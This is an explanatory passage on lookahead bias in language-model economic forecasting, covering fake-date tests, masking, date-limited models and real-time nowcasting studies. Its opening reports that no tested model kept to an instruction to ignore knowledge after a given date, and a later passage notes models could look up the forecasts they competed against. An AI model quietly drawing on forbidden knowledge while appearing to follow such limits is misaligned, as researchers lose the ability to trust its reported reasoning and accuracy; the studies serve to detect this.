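In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), economists at the Bank of Russia, test whether a language model follows an instruction to ignore what it knows about events after a given date. They also give the model some economic statistics and a date to treat as today. In their example, the model must ignore everything after May 2002, except that it is told that today is 15 May 2005, that the American central bank's interest rate is 3.0%, and what growth and inflation are. It then has to forecast the interest rate a year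 ahead. They repeat the question many times, and then again with today's date moved far into the future and everything else unchanged. A model that used only the permitted information would give the same spread of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

One published reply, from the Chinese model Kimi-K2, contains a long explanation of how experience from the 1990s implies an interest rate of 5.0%. The Federal Reserve did raise its rate to 5.0% in May 2006. This one correct answer proves little, because steady quarter-point rises were a reasonable guess. The detailed reasoning also doesn't show whether the answer came from the model's training data.

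Eliseev and Seleznev add that tests on past data can overstate a model's accuracy even when it doesn't use knowledge of the outcome. A model tested on 2020 has already been trained on medical reports, policy announcements and speeches from that period that the researcher never put in the prompt. It has no such background when forecasting next month, so those forecasts may be worse than the test suggests. Letting the model search the internet can help, but the search results may be incomplete.

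Masking, which means removing names, dates and numbers from the text, works only partly. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statement of an earnings call by Ethan Allen, an American furniture maker, GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. For each of the seven largest American technology companies, it named the right company in more than 85% of masked calls. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also cite a study in which masked text kept much the same sentiment scores as the original, so for some tasks the leak through names may be small. Newspaper articles about the pandemic would be very hard to mask, because removing references to the virus, the closures and the wage subsidies would leave little to score.

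Training a model only on older text prevents the leak. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces a series of models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Economists could use the 2019 model to score articles from early 2020, because its training text contains nothing about what followed. The drawback is that these models are small, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numerical weights that a model learns in training). Eliseev and Seleznev describe such models as several orders of magnitude smaller than current commercial ones. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion words and word parts, that come close to ordinary models of a similar size in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension.

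*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on what text can predict. If a large commercial model does much better than a small date-limited one, the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from skill or memory. Instead of limiting the training data, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy comes from memorised data.

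Researchers can also limit a test to events after the model's training data end. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend this but warn that a short sample from the later period can't confirm results from earlier years, because it has too little statistical power to detect a difference. For GDP, the sample grows by only four quarterly figures a year, and it contains no crisis like that of 2020.

ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation were about as good as existing benchmarks in simulated tests on past data. But when Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected its forecasts in real time for *ChatMacro*, the forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale".

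### A test in real time

Zhao and colleagues took the strictest approach in their August 2026 study and collected every nowcast before the official figure was released. They covered 16 American indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payroll employment and retail sales. Four language models with web search made a new nowcast every hour, from the last week of the month being estimated until the official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026. When the researchers let one model, GPT-5, continue after a release, its nowcasts moved to the published figure within a day, so including nowcasts made after a release would quickly spoil the test.

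The main benchmark was the median forecast of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The study's main score doesn't use the RMSFE. It uses past data on how much share prices usually move when a figure differs from the economists' median. Each nowcast then implies a price movement, which the researchers compare with the actual movement from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it:

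score = (squared errors of the median − squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of the two)

A score of zero means the model did as well as the economists. GPT-5 tied them with a score of +0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored below zero, and the smaller Qwen did no better than a simple extrapolation of past values. The models beat the economists on production and housing but did worse on spending and inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

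Zhao and colleagues prompted the models to search the web for official releases, expert forecasts, market movements and news, rather than giving them a set of newspaper articles. The study therefore cannot show what news text adds to the other data. The models could also look up the forecasts they were competing with. Three checks found no evidence of copying, but a model can use a forecast without repeating it. In the one revision that the researchers trace in detail, GPT-5 raised its estimate of March inflation from about 2.7% to about 3% on 8 April 2026. An official report on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting were published that day, so the change may have had little to do with newspapers.

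A follow-up in July and August 2026 tested a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 models, in which one did the research and another independently checked the result. The team scored +0.020, against −0.080 for a single model. The single model predicted larger surprises than occurred and got their direction right only 38% of the time. The team's forecasts stayed closer to the economists' median and got the direction right 54% of the time.

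In a separate test, the researchers placed a one-dollar bet every hour on each model's nowcast at prediction-market prices. All four models made money on GDP, and three beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast did best. These results are weaker evidence than the number of bets suggests. All 1,423 of GPT-5's GDP bets in the March window depended on the same official figure.
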